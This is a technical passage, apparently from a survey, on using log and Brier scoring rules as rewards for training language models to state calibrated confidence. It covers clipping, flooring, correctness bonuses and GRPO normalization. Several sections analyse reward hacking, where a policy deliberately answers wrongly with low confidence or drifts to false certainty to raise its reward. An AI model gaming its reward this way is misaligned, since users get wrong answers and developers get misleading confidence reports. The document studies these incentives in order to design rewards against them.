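Replacing any probability below a limit ε with ε keeps the reward finite, but a very small ε leaves most of the noise. Suppose a policy answers a question correctly 70% of the time and reports 70%, except that one response in 1,000 reports 100% and is still right only 70% of the time. A wrong answer reported at 100% earns ln ε. Only 0.03% of responses are wrong and report 100%, but they add roughly 0.0003 × (ln ε)² to the variance of the reward.

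| Reward | Worst penalty | Variance if every report is 70% | Variance if one report in 1,000 is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 1 | 0.0336 | 0.0338 |
| Log, limit of 10⁻³ | 6.9 | 0.151 | 0.163 |
| Log, limit of 10⁻¹⁵ | 34.5 | 0.151 | 0.496 |

The rare reports raise the variance by about 8% with a limit of 10⁻³ and more than triple it with a limit of 10⁻¹⁵, because a penalty five times as large contributes 25 times as much variance. Even with the smaller limit, the average reward falls by only 0.01, but training would need more than three times as many responses to estimate that average as precisely as it could without the rare reports.

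The noise also comes in bursts. A batch of 2,048 responses, the size that Damani and colleagues used, would contain at least one wrong and certain response about 46% of the time. The policy would therefore receive a penalty of 34.5 in some steps and no penalty close to that size in others.

The usual safeguards only partly help. PPO and GRPO limit how far a token's probability can move when they reuse a batch of responses, but they don't limit the advantage. Gradient clipping, which shrinks large gradients to a fixed length, prevents a huge step, but it shrinks every other question's contribution by the same factor as the outlier's, so the outlier still largely determines the direction of the update.

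### Separating noise from bad incentives

Experiments with stated confidence rarely show which of the two problems caused a failure. Tan and colleagues blame incentives for the accuracy lost in their experiments, where the grader's limit on reported confidence kept the log penalty below 5.4. Giving the log score about a fifth of the weight preserved accuracy but also reduced the largest penalty to 1, so either problem could explain the result. The collapse under the double-weight Brier score is better evidence that incentives were the cause, because that score is bounded.

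They tested the opposite combination, sound incentives with a large penalty, using a Brier-log hybrid that penalizes a wrong answer at the highest confidence by 4.3. On BigMath and both versions of HotpotQA, accuracy was within three points of what a correctness reward produced, but on DeepMath it was much lower.

| DeepMath questions | Correctness only | Brier, bonus of 1 | Brier-log hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
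| Easy | 53.1% | 51.1% | 33.1% |
| Medium | 39.4% | 38.0% | 22.6% |
| Hard | 41.9% | 39.8% | 29.2% |

This is a large exception to Tan and colleagues' conclusion that safe rewards leave accuracy mostly unchanged. Two other safe rewards in the same experiment, with worst penalties of about 1.2 and 1.7, stayed within four points of the correctness reward on DeepMath. This suggests that large penalties can hurt even when incentives are sound. But the hybrid also gives the policy only about half as much incentive as the Brier reward to improve on hard questions, which could explain part of the loss.

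Two comparisons described earlier, by Damani and colleagues on HotpotQA and by Pavlenko and colleagues on the confidence block, found less harm from the log score. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the log score separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the model trained with the Brier score (AUROC of 0.68 versus 0.69). Neither comparison shows training breaking down because of the log score's noise alone.

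### Trouble with related rewards

Clearer reports of instability come from experiments in which the reward depends on the probability the model gives to a known answer or action, rather than on a confidence that the model states.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, trained agents that act on images, such as a player crossing a hazardous grid in the game FrozenLake. After each move, the model is given descriptions of the situation before and after, and rates every possible action from −5 to 5 as the cause of the change. One version of the reward converts these ratings to probabilities, then takes the log probability of the action the agent took and subtracts the log probability for a random guess.

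With four possible actions, a model that assigns 99.9% probability to the right one gets a reward of +1.38. If it assigns 0.1%, it gets about −5.5 (the paper prints −5.62, a small error). In one worked example, the model rates the right action −5 and a wrong one 5, and gets −8.61. Liu and colleagues point out that this makes the reward hard to weight, because a weight small enough to keep the penalties from outweighing the reward for winning the game also makes the +1.38 negligible.

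On FrozenLake, the log reward reached a success rate of about 53% in training, with high variance, which the paper attributes to very large penalties for low probabilities. A simple reward for naming the right action reached about 30%. A bounded reward did best of the three. It equals the right action's rating minus the highest rating of any other action, divided by 10, which gives −1 in the worked example.

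Ratings in this experiment were limited to between −5 and 5, so the log reward with four actions couldn't fall below about −9.7. The result is therefore evidence that a large, lopsided penalty can destabilize training even when it is finite. It doesn't isolate the logarithm's effect, though, because the bounded reward also makes a different comparison, between the right action and the highest-rated wrong one.

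Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, found a related problem with a reward that uses no logarithm. Their model reasons about a question, and the reward is based on the probabilities it then gives to the tokens of the reference answer. Multiplying those probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole answer, but one unlikely token can dominate the product. If the probabilities are 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but increases the average only from 0.54 to 0.55.

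Using the product of the probabilities instead of their average cut accuracy from 55.4% to 33.5% on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, and from 56.5% to 34.2% on Minerva, a set of mathematics problems. Both scores are below the 41.4% and 37.6% the model had before training. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to high variance. A product of probabilities lies between 0 and 1, so an unlimited penalty can't be the cause. A logarithm would have turned every tenfold difference in likelihood into a difference of 2.3, however small the likelihoods were. The experiment shows that training can also go badly with a bounded reward, but it provides little evidence about the log score.

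### Where log-probability rewards work

The strongest evidence against a general verdict comes from Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026). *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* compares several rewards on two three-billion-parameter models, one Llama and one Qwen. The log-probability reward is ln π(a* | x, z), where x is the question, z is the model's reasoning and a* is the reference answer. The algorithm computes this probability directly, so the model doesn't need to sample an answer or state a confidence.

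Two of their datasets, MATH and DeepScaleR, contain math problems with short answers. The table compares the log-probability reward with an ordinary correctness reward, with 32 responses per question. "Greedy" accuracy is measured on answers built from the most likely token at each step, and "sampled" accuracy on answers drawn at random from the model's distribution. Perplexity is lower when the model gives the reference answer a higher probability, and the best possible value is 1.

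| Model and dataset | Correctness: greedy, sampled | Log-probability: greedy, sampled | Perplexity: correctness, log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 42.7%, 41.4% | 43.3%, 34.7% | 13.9, 2.2 |
| Qwen, MATH | 55.9%, 55.4% | 56.8%, 44.2% | 8.3, 1.6 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 28.6%, 28.5% | 32.4%, 18.0% | 16.9, 2.3 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 38.3%, 38.6% | 37.9%, 25.8% | 34.9, 1.8 |

With greedy answers, the log-probability reward roughly matched or beat the correctness reward in all four cases. With sampled answers, it was 7 to 13 points worse. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that training with the log-probability reward leaves some probability on every plausible answer, so the model is rarely confident and wrong. This improves perplexity but makes wrong answers more common under random sampling. With only four responses per question, the log-probability reward fell behind on greedy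 answers in three of the four cases, by one and a half to two points. Each figure averages only two runs, so differences this small may be due to chance.

The other two datasets, Alpaca (general instructions) and a set of mathematical proofs, have long answers. On these, the log-probability reward matched supervised training, and it lowered Llama's perplexity on the proofs from 3.62 to 3.04. Using the probability without the logarithm did not improve results on the proofs, because the chance of reproducing a whole proof word for word is so close to zero that all responses get practically the same reward. The logarithm restores the differences between their rewards because it is steep near zero, the same property that causes trouble for stated confidence.

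Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that log-probability rewards are the only kind that performs well in every setting, but two results qualify this. First, on the proofs, Llama's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to about nine, including formatting, so the model matched supervised training largely by ceasing to reason. Penalizing short reasoning kept it longer but worsened the results. Second, a bounded reward, the average probability of the answer's tokens, came within 0.03 of the log-probability reward's perplexity on all the long-answer tests.

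In *GeneralThinker*, Piao and Park (2026) also found no general harm from a log-likelihood reward. Training with it gave an average score of 31.49% on mathematics and science tests, compared with 31.48% for a right-or-wrong reward. On general knowledge tests, the averages were 36.37% and 34.56%, respectively.

### Why the results differ

One reason is that a reference answer's probability comes from the model's own output distribution, which gives every token a nonzero probability, whereas a model that writes "100%" gives the other outcome exactly zero. The policy also can't change the reference answer, so it earns the most reward by making that answer certain and gains nothing from deliberate errors.

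The gradient is different too. The reward in Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiments depends directly on the model's parameters, so its expected gradient has two parts:

E[ln π(a* | x, z) · ∇ ln π(z | x) + ∇ ln π(a* | x, z)].

The first part is the usual policy gradient, in which the raw log-probability multiplies the gradient of the sampled reasoning. The second is ordinary supervised training on the reference answer, where the singularity cancels as it does in q − y. If every response in a group gives the reference answer a probability of one in a million, all the rewards are −13.8, so the advantages are zero and the first part contributes nothing. The second part still raises the answer's probability at nearly full strength. Stated confidence has no second part, so if all eight responses report 99.9% and all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group.

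Their training set-up also limits the damage from outliers by shrinking any gradient longer than 1.0 to that length. It also subtracts from each reward the average reward of the other responses in the group, which removes any penalty they all share, such as the low probability of any long answer. But this subtraction doesn't reduce the penalty for a single outlier. In the group of eight forecasts, it would make the outlier's advantage −5.70 instead of −4.99.

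The supervised part can't be the whole explanation, because Piao and Park describe a method without it, in which the log-likelihood only multiplies the policy gradient. But their algorithm divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, so no single response can have an arbitrarily large advantage.

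## Clipping and flooring the log score

Researchers limit the log score's penalty in two ways that are easy to confuse. With a limit of 0.001, *clipping* lowers any report above 99.9% to 99.9% and raises any report below 0.1% to 0.1%. *Flooring* changes only the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome, raising it to 0.001 if it was lower, so a correct report of 100% stays at 100%.

Clipping and flooring both cap the penalty at ln(1/0.001), or about 6.9. Their rewards differ only when an extreme report turns out to be correct. A correct report of 100% earns ln 0.999, about −0.001, under clipping and 0 under flooring. Because of this small difference, clipping keeps the rule proper and flooring does not.

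Tan and colleagues trace the idea of limiting the log score to a "truncated logarithmic scoring system" in a 1966 *Psychometrika* paper by Emir Shuford, Arthur Albert and Edward Massengill.

### Clipping hides differences near the ends

Call the limit ε and the clipped report q′. If the true probability is p, the expected reward is the ordinary log score of q′:

p ln q′ + (1 − p) ln(1 − q′).

The expected score rises as q′ moves toward p from either side, so the model should bring q′ as close to p as the limit allows. When p lies between ε and 1 − ε, only the honest report does that. When p is above 1 − ε, the best q′ is 1 − ε, and every report from 1 − ε to 1, including the honest one, produces it. No false report has a higher expected score than the honest one, so the clipped score is proper. It is not strictly proper, because some false reports tie with the honest one.

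With a limit of 0.05, reports of 95%, 96% and 100% for an event with a 96% chance all earn −0.169 on average. The model can't learn from the reward which of the three to give, and it isn't penalized if it drifts to 100%. Its error is at most five percentage points, the size of the limit, but that may be too much for a reader who wants to act only on answers that are at least 99% certain. Bani-Harouni and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't learn differences within the clipped range, but argue that the effect is negligible if the limit is small enough.

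### Flooring rewards false certainty

*AlphaBet* floors its log reward at 0.001 and proves that the result is not proper. Suppose one of two outcomes has probability 1 − δ, where δ is smaller than the floor. The honest forecast earns on average

(1 − δ) ln(1 − δ) + δ ln 0.001,

because the floor replaces δ in the second logarithm. A forecast of 100% earns

(1 − δ) ln 1 + δ ln 0.001 = δ ln 0.001.

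The forecast of 100% has a higher expected score, by −(1 − δ) ln(1 − δ). Both forecasts receive the same penalty if the unlikely outcome happens, but the forecast of 100% earns slightly more if the likely outcome happens.

The proof covers events surer than 99.9%, but the distortion reaches further. When δ is above the floor, honesty does reduce the penalty for a surprise, though not always by enough to pay for itself. Reports above the limit earn more the closer they come to 100%, so the honest report has to compete only with 100% itself. It loses whenever

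δ ln ε > (1 − δ) ln(1 − δ) + δ ln δ.

For small δ, the term (1 − δ) ln(1 − δ) is close to −δ. Dividing by δ leaves ln ε > ln δ − 1, which means δ < eε, where e is about 2.718. With a floor of 0.001, the best report is 100% for any event with a chance above about 99.73%, and 0% for any event with a chance below about 0.27%. Flooring therefore distorts reports over a range nearly three times as wide as the range clipping blurs.

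With a floor of 0.001, the expected gain from claiming certainty is greatest when δ, the probability of being wrong, equals the floor, and even then it is only about 0.001 per forecast. That is tiny compared with the ordinary noise in the reward, so the model may never learn to exploit it. With a floor of 0.05, the gain can reach almost 0.05, and the best report is 100% whenever the model's confidence is above 87.3%.

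A floor is easier to exploit when a forecast has many possible outcomes. Suppose one outcome has a 98% chance and ten others have 0.2% each. With a floor of 0.001, the honest forecast scores −0.144 on average, while giving 100% to the favorite scores −0.138. Each unlikely outcome is rare enough that ignoring it raises the expected score, so the forecaster gains by ignoring all ten, even though one of them happens 2% of the time.

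These distortions are unlikely to have affected the main results of *AlphaBet*, which used the Brier score. The floored log score appears only in a comparison of training algorithms. The floor is useful there because forecasts can contain exact zeros after the grader sets negative entries to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1.

The floor also provides a natural reward for unreadable responses. When the log score has no lower limit, there is no safe choice for this reward. *AlphaBet* gives a response without a usable forecast the lowest possible score, −6.91, and deducts a further penalty for the bad format, so even the worst readable forecast earns at least as much as an unreadable response.

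A developer can avoid flooring's defect by limiting which probabilities the model may report. If the response format allows only whole percentages from 1% to 99%, a floor of 0.01 or lower never changes the score, which remains an ordinary log score. The defect arises only when the model can give an outcome a probability below the floor, which in practice usually means that it can answer "100%".

### A printed formula without an upper limit

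Bani-Harouni and colleagues describe clipping the confidence to between 0.001 and 0.999, but the formula in their appendix is different. With confidence q and ε = 0.001, it gives ln(max(q, ε)) for a right answer and ln(min(1 − q, 1 − ε)) for a wrong one.

The second expression limits 1 − q at the wrong end. When q is close to 0, it lowers 1 − q from nearly 1 to 0.999, although the logarithm is already finite there. When q is 1, the smaller of 0 and 0.999 is 0, so the reward is ln 0, or minus infinity. Read literally, the formula does not limit the penalty for a fully confident wrong answer, which is the mistake an overconfident model makes most.

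This is almost certainly a misprint. Bani-Harouni and colleagues report rewards from −1 to 1, which would be impossible with an infinite penalty. Their untrained model also mostly reported 8 or more on a scale from 0 to 10, so wrong answers at 10 would have broken the training early.

The obvious correction is to replace the second expression with ln(max(1 − q, ε)), but that gives flooring, and the text describes clipping. The choice barely matters on the paper's scale, because only reports of 0 and 10 fall outside the limits, and a right answer at 10 earns ln 1 = 0 under flooring or ln 0.999 ≈ −0.001 under clipping.

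### When a report of "10" pays

The coarse scale has a larger effect than the exact form of the limit. Between 9 and 10 there is nothing, so a model that thinks it is 95% likely to be right has to pick one of them. Under clipping, a report of 10 counts as 99.9% and a report of 9 as 90%. Moving from 9 to 10 gains ln(0.999/0.9), about 0.104, if the answer is right, and loses ln(0.1/0.001), about 4.605, if it is wrong. The move pays only if

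0.104p > 4.605(1 − p),

which requires p to be above 97.8%. Flooring gives the same threshold to one decimal place.

Assuming a linear conversion to the reported scale from −1 to 1, raising confidence from 9 to 10 increases the reward for a right answer by only 0.03, from 0.97 to 1.00. It lowers the reward for a wrong answer by 1.33, from 0.33 to −1.00.

By the same calculation, the switch from 8 to 9 comes at 85.5%, so 9 is the best report for every probability between 85.5% and 97.8%. Tan and colleagues prove that when a model can choose only from a list of values, the best report under a proper rule is one of the two values on either side of the true probability, but not necessarily the nearer one. At 97%, for example, 9 is a better report than 10, even though 10 is nearer. Under the Brier score, the switch from 9 to 10 would come at the midpoint, 95%.

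Some apparent underconfidence near the top of the scale is therefore the best response to the reward. A model that is right 97% of the time and always reports 9 has a calibration error of seven points, which further training with this rule would not remove but a finer scale would. If the model reports whole percentages and the limit is still 0.001, "100%" has a better expected score than "99%" when the probability of being right is above about 99.6%.

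A smaller limit has the opposite effect on a coarse scale. With a limit of one in a million, a report of 10 would have a higher expected score than 9 only when the probability is above 99.1%, so 9 would be the best report over an even wider range of probabilities.

### A limit makes a finite bonus sufficient

Without a limit, no fixed correctness bonus is large enough for the log score. With clipping, the score's advantage for a wrong answer over a right one with the same report is largest at the lowest clipped report, ε, where it is ln(1 − ε) − ln ε. The bonus λ is therefore large enough if

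λ ≥ ln((1 − ε)/ε).

This equals 2.94 for a limit of 0.05, 4.60 for 0.01 and 6.91 for 0.001. Flooring requires slightly more, ln(1/ε), because a wrong answer reported at 0% earns exactly 0.

Clipping the log score without a matching bonus doesn't prevent hacking. With a bonus of 1 and clipping at 0.001, the break-even probability is still about 65%, because clipping leaves the score unchanged at almost all probabilities.

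Bani-Harouni and colleagues noticed that their reward is the same for a wrong answer with no confidence as for a right answer with full confidence, so they added a bonus of 0.25 for right answers to discourage deliberate errors. On their scale from −1 to 1, the bonus would have to be 2 to remove the incentive entirely. With a bonus of 0.25, a deliberately wrong answer with no confidence still has the higher expected reward unless the model's chance of being right is above about 70%. This did no harm in their experiments because their method trains only the confidence report, but the same reward could encourage wrong answers in a system that also trains the answer.

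*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* includes exactly the required bonus in its reward. With L = ln((1 − ε)/ε), a right answer earns ln(q′/ε)/L and a wrong one earns ln((1 − q′)/(1 − ε))/L. Both earn 0 at the lowest report, and at the highest they earn 1 and −1 respectively. Multiplied by L, this reward equals the clipped log score plus a bonus of L for right answers and a negligible constant for every answer.

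Its derivation also relates the limit to how users act on answers. The Brier reward with a bonus of 1 gives equal weight to every threshold t at which a user might act on an answer. The log version weights each threshold by 1/(t(1 − t)), which gives far more weight to users who act on almost any answer or almost none. The penalty is unlimited because the total weight is infinite when the thresholds run all the way to 0 and 1. Leaving out thresholds below ε and above 1 − ε makes the total finite.

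Choosing a limit of 0.001 thus means deciding that nobody needs to act on a difference between 99.9% and 100%. Even with this limit, a third of the weight falls on thresholds below 1% or above 99%. A developer whose users rarely care about such thresholds has a reason to choose a larger limit or the Brier score.

### A test of the rescaled log score

A developer can scale down the log score instead of raising the bonus, since only their ratio affects the incentives. Tan and colleagues kept the bonus at 1 and multiplied the log score by 1/ln 202, or about 0.19.

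The number 202 comes from their grader, which converts a reported confidence c, from 0 to 100, to (c + 0.5)/101, so the lowest possible value is 1/202. At that value, a right answer earns 1 + ln(1/202)/ln 202, which is exactly 0, and a wrong answer earns about −0.001. The right answer therefore earns slightly more, and the difference grows as the reported confidence rises. For finer confidence scales, they suggest clipping confidence to between 1/203 and 202/203, which makes the two rewards exactly equal at the lower limit.

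The experiments showed no evidence of hacking. On BigMath and both versions of HotpotQA, Qwen 2.5 (3B) rarely abstained, and its accuracy stayed within 1.2 points of its accuracy under the correctness reward at every level of difficulty. The difference from the full-weight log score was largest on DeepMath, where accuracy had collapsed under that score with the same bonus.

| DeepMath questions | Correctness only | Log, full weight | Log, weight 1/ln 202 | Brier, bonus of 1 |
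|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 53.1% | 0.0% | 53.3% | 51.1% |
| Medium | 39.4% | 0.0% | 40.6% | 38.0% |
| Hard | 41.9% | 0.0% | 42.6% | 39.8% |

The rescaled log score did slightly better here than the Brier score, although differences of two or three points between training runs could easily be due to chance. The result is good evidence that the log score can train answers and confidence together when the bonus matches the limit.

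Tan and colleagues add that a weight below 0.1 should make hacking unlikely in practice even without a limit. A weight of 0.1 is equivalent to a bonus of 10, which puts the break-even probability near 0.01%. Few questions leave the model with so low a chance of being right, and hacking on those would lose hardly any right answers. But the penalty for a wrong answer given with exactly 100% confidence is still infinite, so training needs a limit anyway.

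### Mixing with 50% and rescaling the reward

The conversion (c + 0.5)/101 is neither clipping nor flooring. It mixes every report with 50%, giving the report a weight of 100/101 and 50% a weight of 1/101. In general, a mixture that gives 50% a weight of m turns a report q into

q′ = (1 − m)q + m/2.

The lowest possible q′ is m/2, so a limit of ε requires m = 2ε. The log score applies to q′, so the model does best when q′ equals p. The report that achieves this is

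q = p + (p − ½) · m/(1 − m).

With mixing, the best report is further from 50% than the true probability p, unless p is exactly 50%. With a limit of 0.05, the best report is 72.2% when p is 70%, and 94.4% when p is 90%. With clipping at the same limit, the best reports would be 70% and 90%. Unlike clipping, mixing never gives two different reports the same score. But it is no more informative than clipping beyond the limit, because the best report for every probability above 95% is 100%.

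The exaggeration is harmless on the scale that Tan and colleagues used, because it never exceeds half a percentage point, which is no more than the error from rounding to a whole number. With a larger limit, a developer could correct the exaggeration by showing readers q′ instead of q. Otherwise, a model that responds perfectly to its reward would look overconfident if the developer measured calibration on its raw reports.

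Mixing a forecast with equal probabilities for all outcomes has an advantage when there are several outcomes, because the probabilities still add up to 100%. Clipping each probability separately can change that total.

Tan and colleagues prove that linear rescaling, which multiplies the rewards for right and wrong answers by the same positive number and adds the same constant to both, preserves the best report and the protection against hacking. A report that earns more than another on average still does so after rescaling. A clipped log score can therefore be rescaled to the range from −1 to 1 without weakening the incentive for honesty, as long as any bonus is scaled by the same factor.

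Dividing every reward by the same constant leaves outliers just as dominant, so it doesn't replace a limit on the log score. If one response's advantage is 14 times another's, dividing every reward by 7 leaves the ratio at 14.

### Choosing the limit

A larger limit makes more reports indistinguishable, but a smaller one raises the worst penalty and the bonus it requires, so calibration makes up a smaller share of the total reward. The last column of this table measures that share as the expected reward a model loses by reporting 60% when the true chance is 50%, after the whole reward is scaled so that the bonus is 1.

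| Limit | Worst penalty | Smallest sufficient bonus | Clipping: reports tie above | Flooring: 100% is the best report above | Cost of reporting 60% for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 95% | 87.3% | 0.0069 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 99% | 97.3% | 0.0044 |
| 1/202 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 99.5% | 98.7% | 0.0038 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 99.9% | 99.73% | 0.0030 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | 13.8 | 99.9999% | 99.9997% | 0.0015 |
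| Brier score, no limit | 1 | 1 | None | None | 0.0100 |

The bonuses are those for clipping, and the same ranges apply, mirrored, near 0%. With a limit of 0.001, the log score penalizes this error less than a third as much as the Brier score does. Near certainty, the log score penalizes errors more. With the weight of 1/ln 202, reporting 90% for an event with a 99% chance lowers the expected score by 0.0134, compared with 0.0081 under the Brier score. The log score suits tasks where the difference between 90% and 99% matters most, while the Brier score suits tasks where most answers are moderately uncertain.

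A limit can also apply to the forecast that readers see. *AlphaBet* compares its trained agent with BLF, a forecasting method that doesn't train the model and keeps yes-or-no forecasts between 5% and 95%. An event with a 99.9% chance therefore gets a forecast of at most 95%, which adds about 0.0024 to the expected squared error. Clipping inside a reward doesn't restrict the model's forecasts in this way.

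The lower and upper limits don't need to be symmetric, because the size of the bonus depends only on the lowest clipped report and the penalty for confident mistakes depends only on the highest. A developer could clip reports to between 5% and 99.9%, which would preserve the distinction between 95% and 99% and require a bonus of only 2.9. The model would then have no reason to distinguish a 1% chance from a 4% chance, but few readers would miss that distinction when an answer is almost certainly wrong. In forecasts of rare disasters, it may be the most important thing the model has to report, but a forecaster that can't influence the event doesn't need a bonus.

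## How normalizing rewards within a group distorts confidence

Standard GRPO computes advantages by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a step called *group normalization*. This can turn a proper scoring rule into an improper training signal, because the divisor depends on the outcome.

When all the responses in a group forecast the same event, they are scored against the same outcome. If a likely event happens, every forecast scores well and the rewards lie close together. If it doesn't happen, the most confident forecasts score far worse than the others, and the rewards spread out. Dividing by the spread therefore shrinks the advantages most after a surprise, which is when overconfident forecasts should lose the most.

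### Two forecasts of the same event

Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening and the policy samples two forecasts, 85% and 95%. The table shows how the 95% forecast does.

| | Event happens (90%) | Event doesn't happen (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score, lead over the 85% forecast | +0.11 | −1.10 | −0.01 |
| Brier score, lead over the 85% forecast | +0.02 | −0.18 | 0 |
| Normalized advantage, either score | +1 | −1 | +0.80 |

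On average, the log score is slightly better for the 85% forecast than for the 95% one, and the Brier score is the same for both because each is five points from the true probability of 90%. With only two rewards in a group, each lies half their difference from the mean, and the standard deviation is also half their difference, so normalization always gives the higher-scoring forecast +1 and the other −1. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that normalization in a group of two keeps only the sign of the difference. The 95% forecast scores higher nine times in ten, so its average advantage is +0.8 and the other's is −0.8. A forecast of 99.9% would beat an honest 90% by the same margin.

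### How the division undoes a proper rule

The same thing happens in larger groups when the forecasts are close together. Near a report q, the score is almost a straight line, with one slope if the event happens and another if it doesn't. Under the log score at 90%, the slopes are about 1.11 and −10. The second slope is nine times as steep, which balances the nine-to-one odds of the event, so a forecaster gains nothing by moving away from 90%.

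The standard deviation of the rewards is the size of the slope times s, the standard deviation of the reports. Dividing by it cancels the slope and leaves only its sign. If the event has probability p and the group's mean report is q̄, a report of qᵢ then has an average advantage of

(2p − 1)(qᵢ − q̄) / s.

For any event more likely than not, this is positive for every report above the group's mean, however high that mean already is. The linear score, −|q − y|, creates the same incentive. It is improper, and the report that maximizes its expected value is always 0% or 100% unless p is exactly one half. Group normalization causes this problem with any smooth score that rises with the report if the event happens and falls if it doesn't, including the Brier score.

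Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, derive a more general formula for large groups, which also covers forecasts that are far apart. Let μ₁ and σ₁ be the mean and standard deviation of the policy's rewards if the event happens, and μ₀ and σ₀ the same if it doesn't. The normalized advantage of a report q is then approximately

(p/σ₁)·[S(q, 1) − μ₁] + ((1 − p)/σ₀)·[S(q, 0) − μ₀].

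GRPO adds a tiny constant to each standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Removing the division by the standard deviation eliminates both standard deviations from the formula, leaving the true advantage multiplied by a constant slightly below 1.

The policy thus learns as if the odds of the event were p/σ₁ to (1 − p)/σ₀. If the true probability is 90% and the forecasts cluster around it, σ₀ is about nine times σ₁. The effective odds then rise from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1, and the best report becomes 98.8%. Once the forecasts reach that level, the effective odds rise to 729 to 1, and the best report becomes 99.9%.

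This feedback starts slowly. Bereket and Leskovec estimated the advantages numerically for an event with a 70% chance of occurring. When the policy spread its forecasts evenly from 1% to 99%, normalization caused almost no bias, because the rewards varied equally under either outcome. When the forecasts clustered around 70%, normalization overestimated the advantages of overconfident reports, and the bias grew as the policy became more confident. They found the same pattern with the Brier score and expected it with other strictly proper rules, but left the general case open.

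### Experiments with a shared outcome

Bereket and Leskovec first trained a simple policy, a table of adjustable probabilities for reports from 1% to 99%. It forecast answers to 10,000 artificial yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own hidden rate of "yes", and was rewarded with the log score. They compared standard GRPO with GRPO without the division, with PPO, and with REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which subtracts the mean reward of the other responses but does not divide.

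They then trained Qwen3-4B, an open language model, on results from a real biology experiment. The model had to predict whether turning down one gene would strongly affect a certain pattern of gene activity in cells. They tested it on genes that were not in the training data.

| Algorithm | Artificial questions: ECE, AUROC, accuracy | Gene experiment: ECE, AUROC, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239, 0.75, 75% | 0.292, 0.69, 67% |
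| GRPO without the division | 0.002, 0.82, 75% | 0.036, 0.72, 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002, 0.82, 75% | 0.040, 0.72, 68% |
| PPO | 0.005, 0.82, 75% | 0.038, 0.72, 67% |

On the artificial questions, the policy trained with standard GRPO ended up forecasting 99% for every category with a rate above one half and 1% for every other category. Accuracy, which counts only whether the forecast was on the right side of 50%, didn't fall. AUROC fell because the policy no longer distinguished a 60% category from a 95% one. Even a very tight limit on how far each update could move the policy made no difference.

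The gene result somewhat overstates the practical harm. Bereket and Leskovec tested standard GRPO at the training step that was best for the other three algorithms, to see how it would eventually behave. Its validation reward had started falling much earlier, so a developer watching that reward would have stopped training sooner.

### Questions with many possible outcomes

*AlphaBet* extends the analysis to forecasts that divide 100% among several outcomes. Its proposition applies when the evidence available to the forecaster is fixed and the group is large. If outcome k has probability p(k), and σ(k) is the standard deviation of the policy's scores when k happens, normalized training pushes the forecast toward a target proportional to p(k)/σ(k). This target matches the outcome probabilities only if all the standard deviations are equal.

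Suppose three outcomes have chances of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the policy's reports for each vary by about three percentage points. Under the log score, the spread of rewards depends on the relative size of that variation, which is 5%, 10% and 30%. The tilted target is then about 78%, 20% and 2%.

The tilt can also flatten a forecast. Suppose a favorite has a 40% chance of winning and six other outcomes have 10% each, and the policy varies only in how much probability it gives the favorite, dividing the rest equally. The favorite is more likely to lose than win, so normalization pushes its target down, to about 31%. *AlphaBet* proves that the target becomes sharper if the less likely outcomes have the larger standard deviations, but this condition does not always hold.

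To test the effect, the researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, with and without the division under both the Brier score and the floored log score. Each group had 16 forecasts. The evaluation covered 3,188 forecasts of events from a prediction market. The Brier loss here adds up the squared errors for all outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2.

| Training reward | Normalized? | Brier loss | Log score | Unusable forecasts |
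|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

Normalization raised the Brier loss by about 0.09 under either reward. The untrained model's loss was 0.731, so training with normalization made the forecasts worse. Giving every outcome the same probability would have had a loss of 0.771.

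Part of the gap under the Brier reward comes from unusable forecasts, which receive the worst possible loss of 2. The normalized model produced many more of them. Excluding them cuts the gap to about 0.04. Under the log reward, excluding them leaves the gap at about 0.09, so nearly all of it comes from usable forecasts.

Among usable forecasts, those from the normalized models were more confident and were worse mainly in calibration. The models were not significantly worse at predicting which outcome would happen, although p-values of 0.099 and 0.114 do not rule out a small loss. The proposition applies only approximately to this experiment because each forecast followed its own search for news, so forecasts in the same group could be based on different evidence.

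### Normalization also limits outliers

Dividing by the group's standard deviation has one benefit for training with the log score. In a group of G responses, no normalized advantage can exceed √(G − 1) in magnitude, however extreme the reward. In the earlier group of eight forecasts, normalization shrinks the 99.9% outlier's advantage from −4.99 to −2.65 and the others' from +0.71 to +0.38. The normalized values stay the same if the outlier moves closer to 100% or if the Brier score replaces the log score.

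Removing the division therefore restores the incentive for honesty but exposes training to the log score's outliers. Turtel and colleagues removed it in one version of their forecasting model. They acknowledge that this makes training more sensitive to outliers and note that the Brier score's fixed range reduces this sensitivity.

Without division by the group's standard deviation, the log score needs a limit on reported probabilities to keep advantages bounded. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B this way on 5,120 questions about real events, keeping forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%. With four forecasts per event, the worst possible advantage was about −5.2, compared with −1.7 under normalization. Training remained stable. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, ECE fell from 0.218 to 0.104 and the Brier loss from 0.247 to 0.179,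 and both improved throughout training. They ran no normalized version for comparison, so the result shows only that the log score can work without the division.

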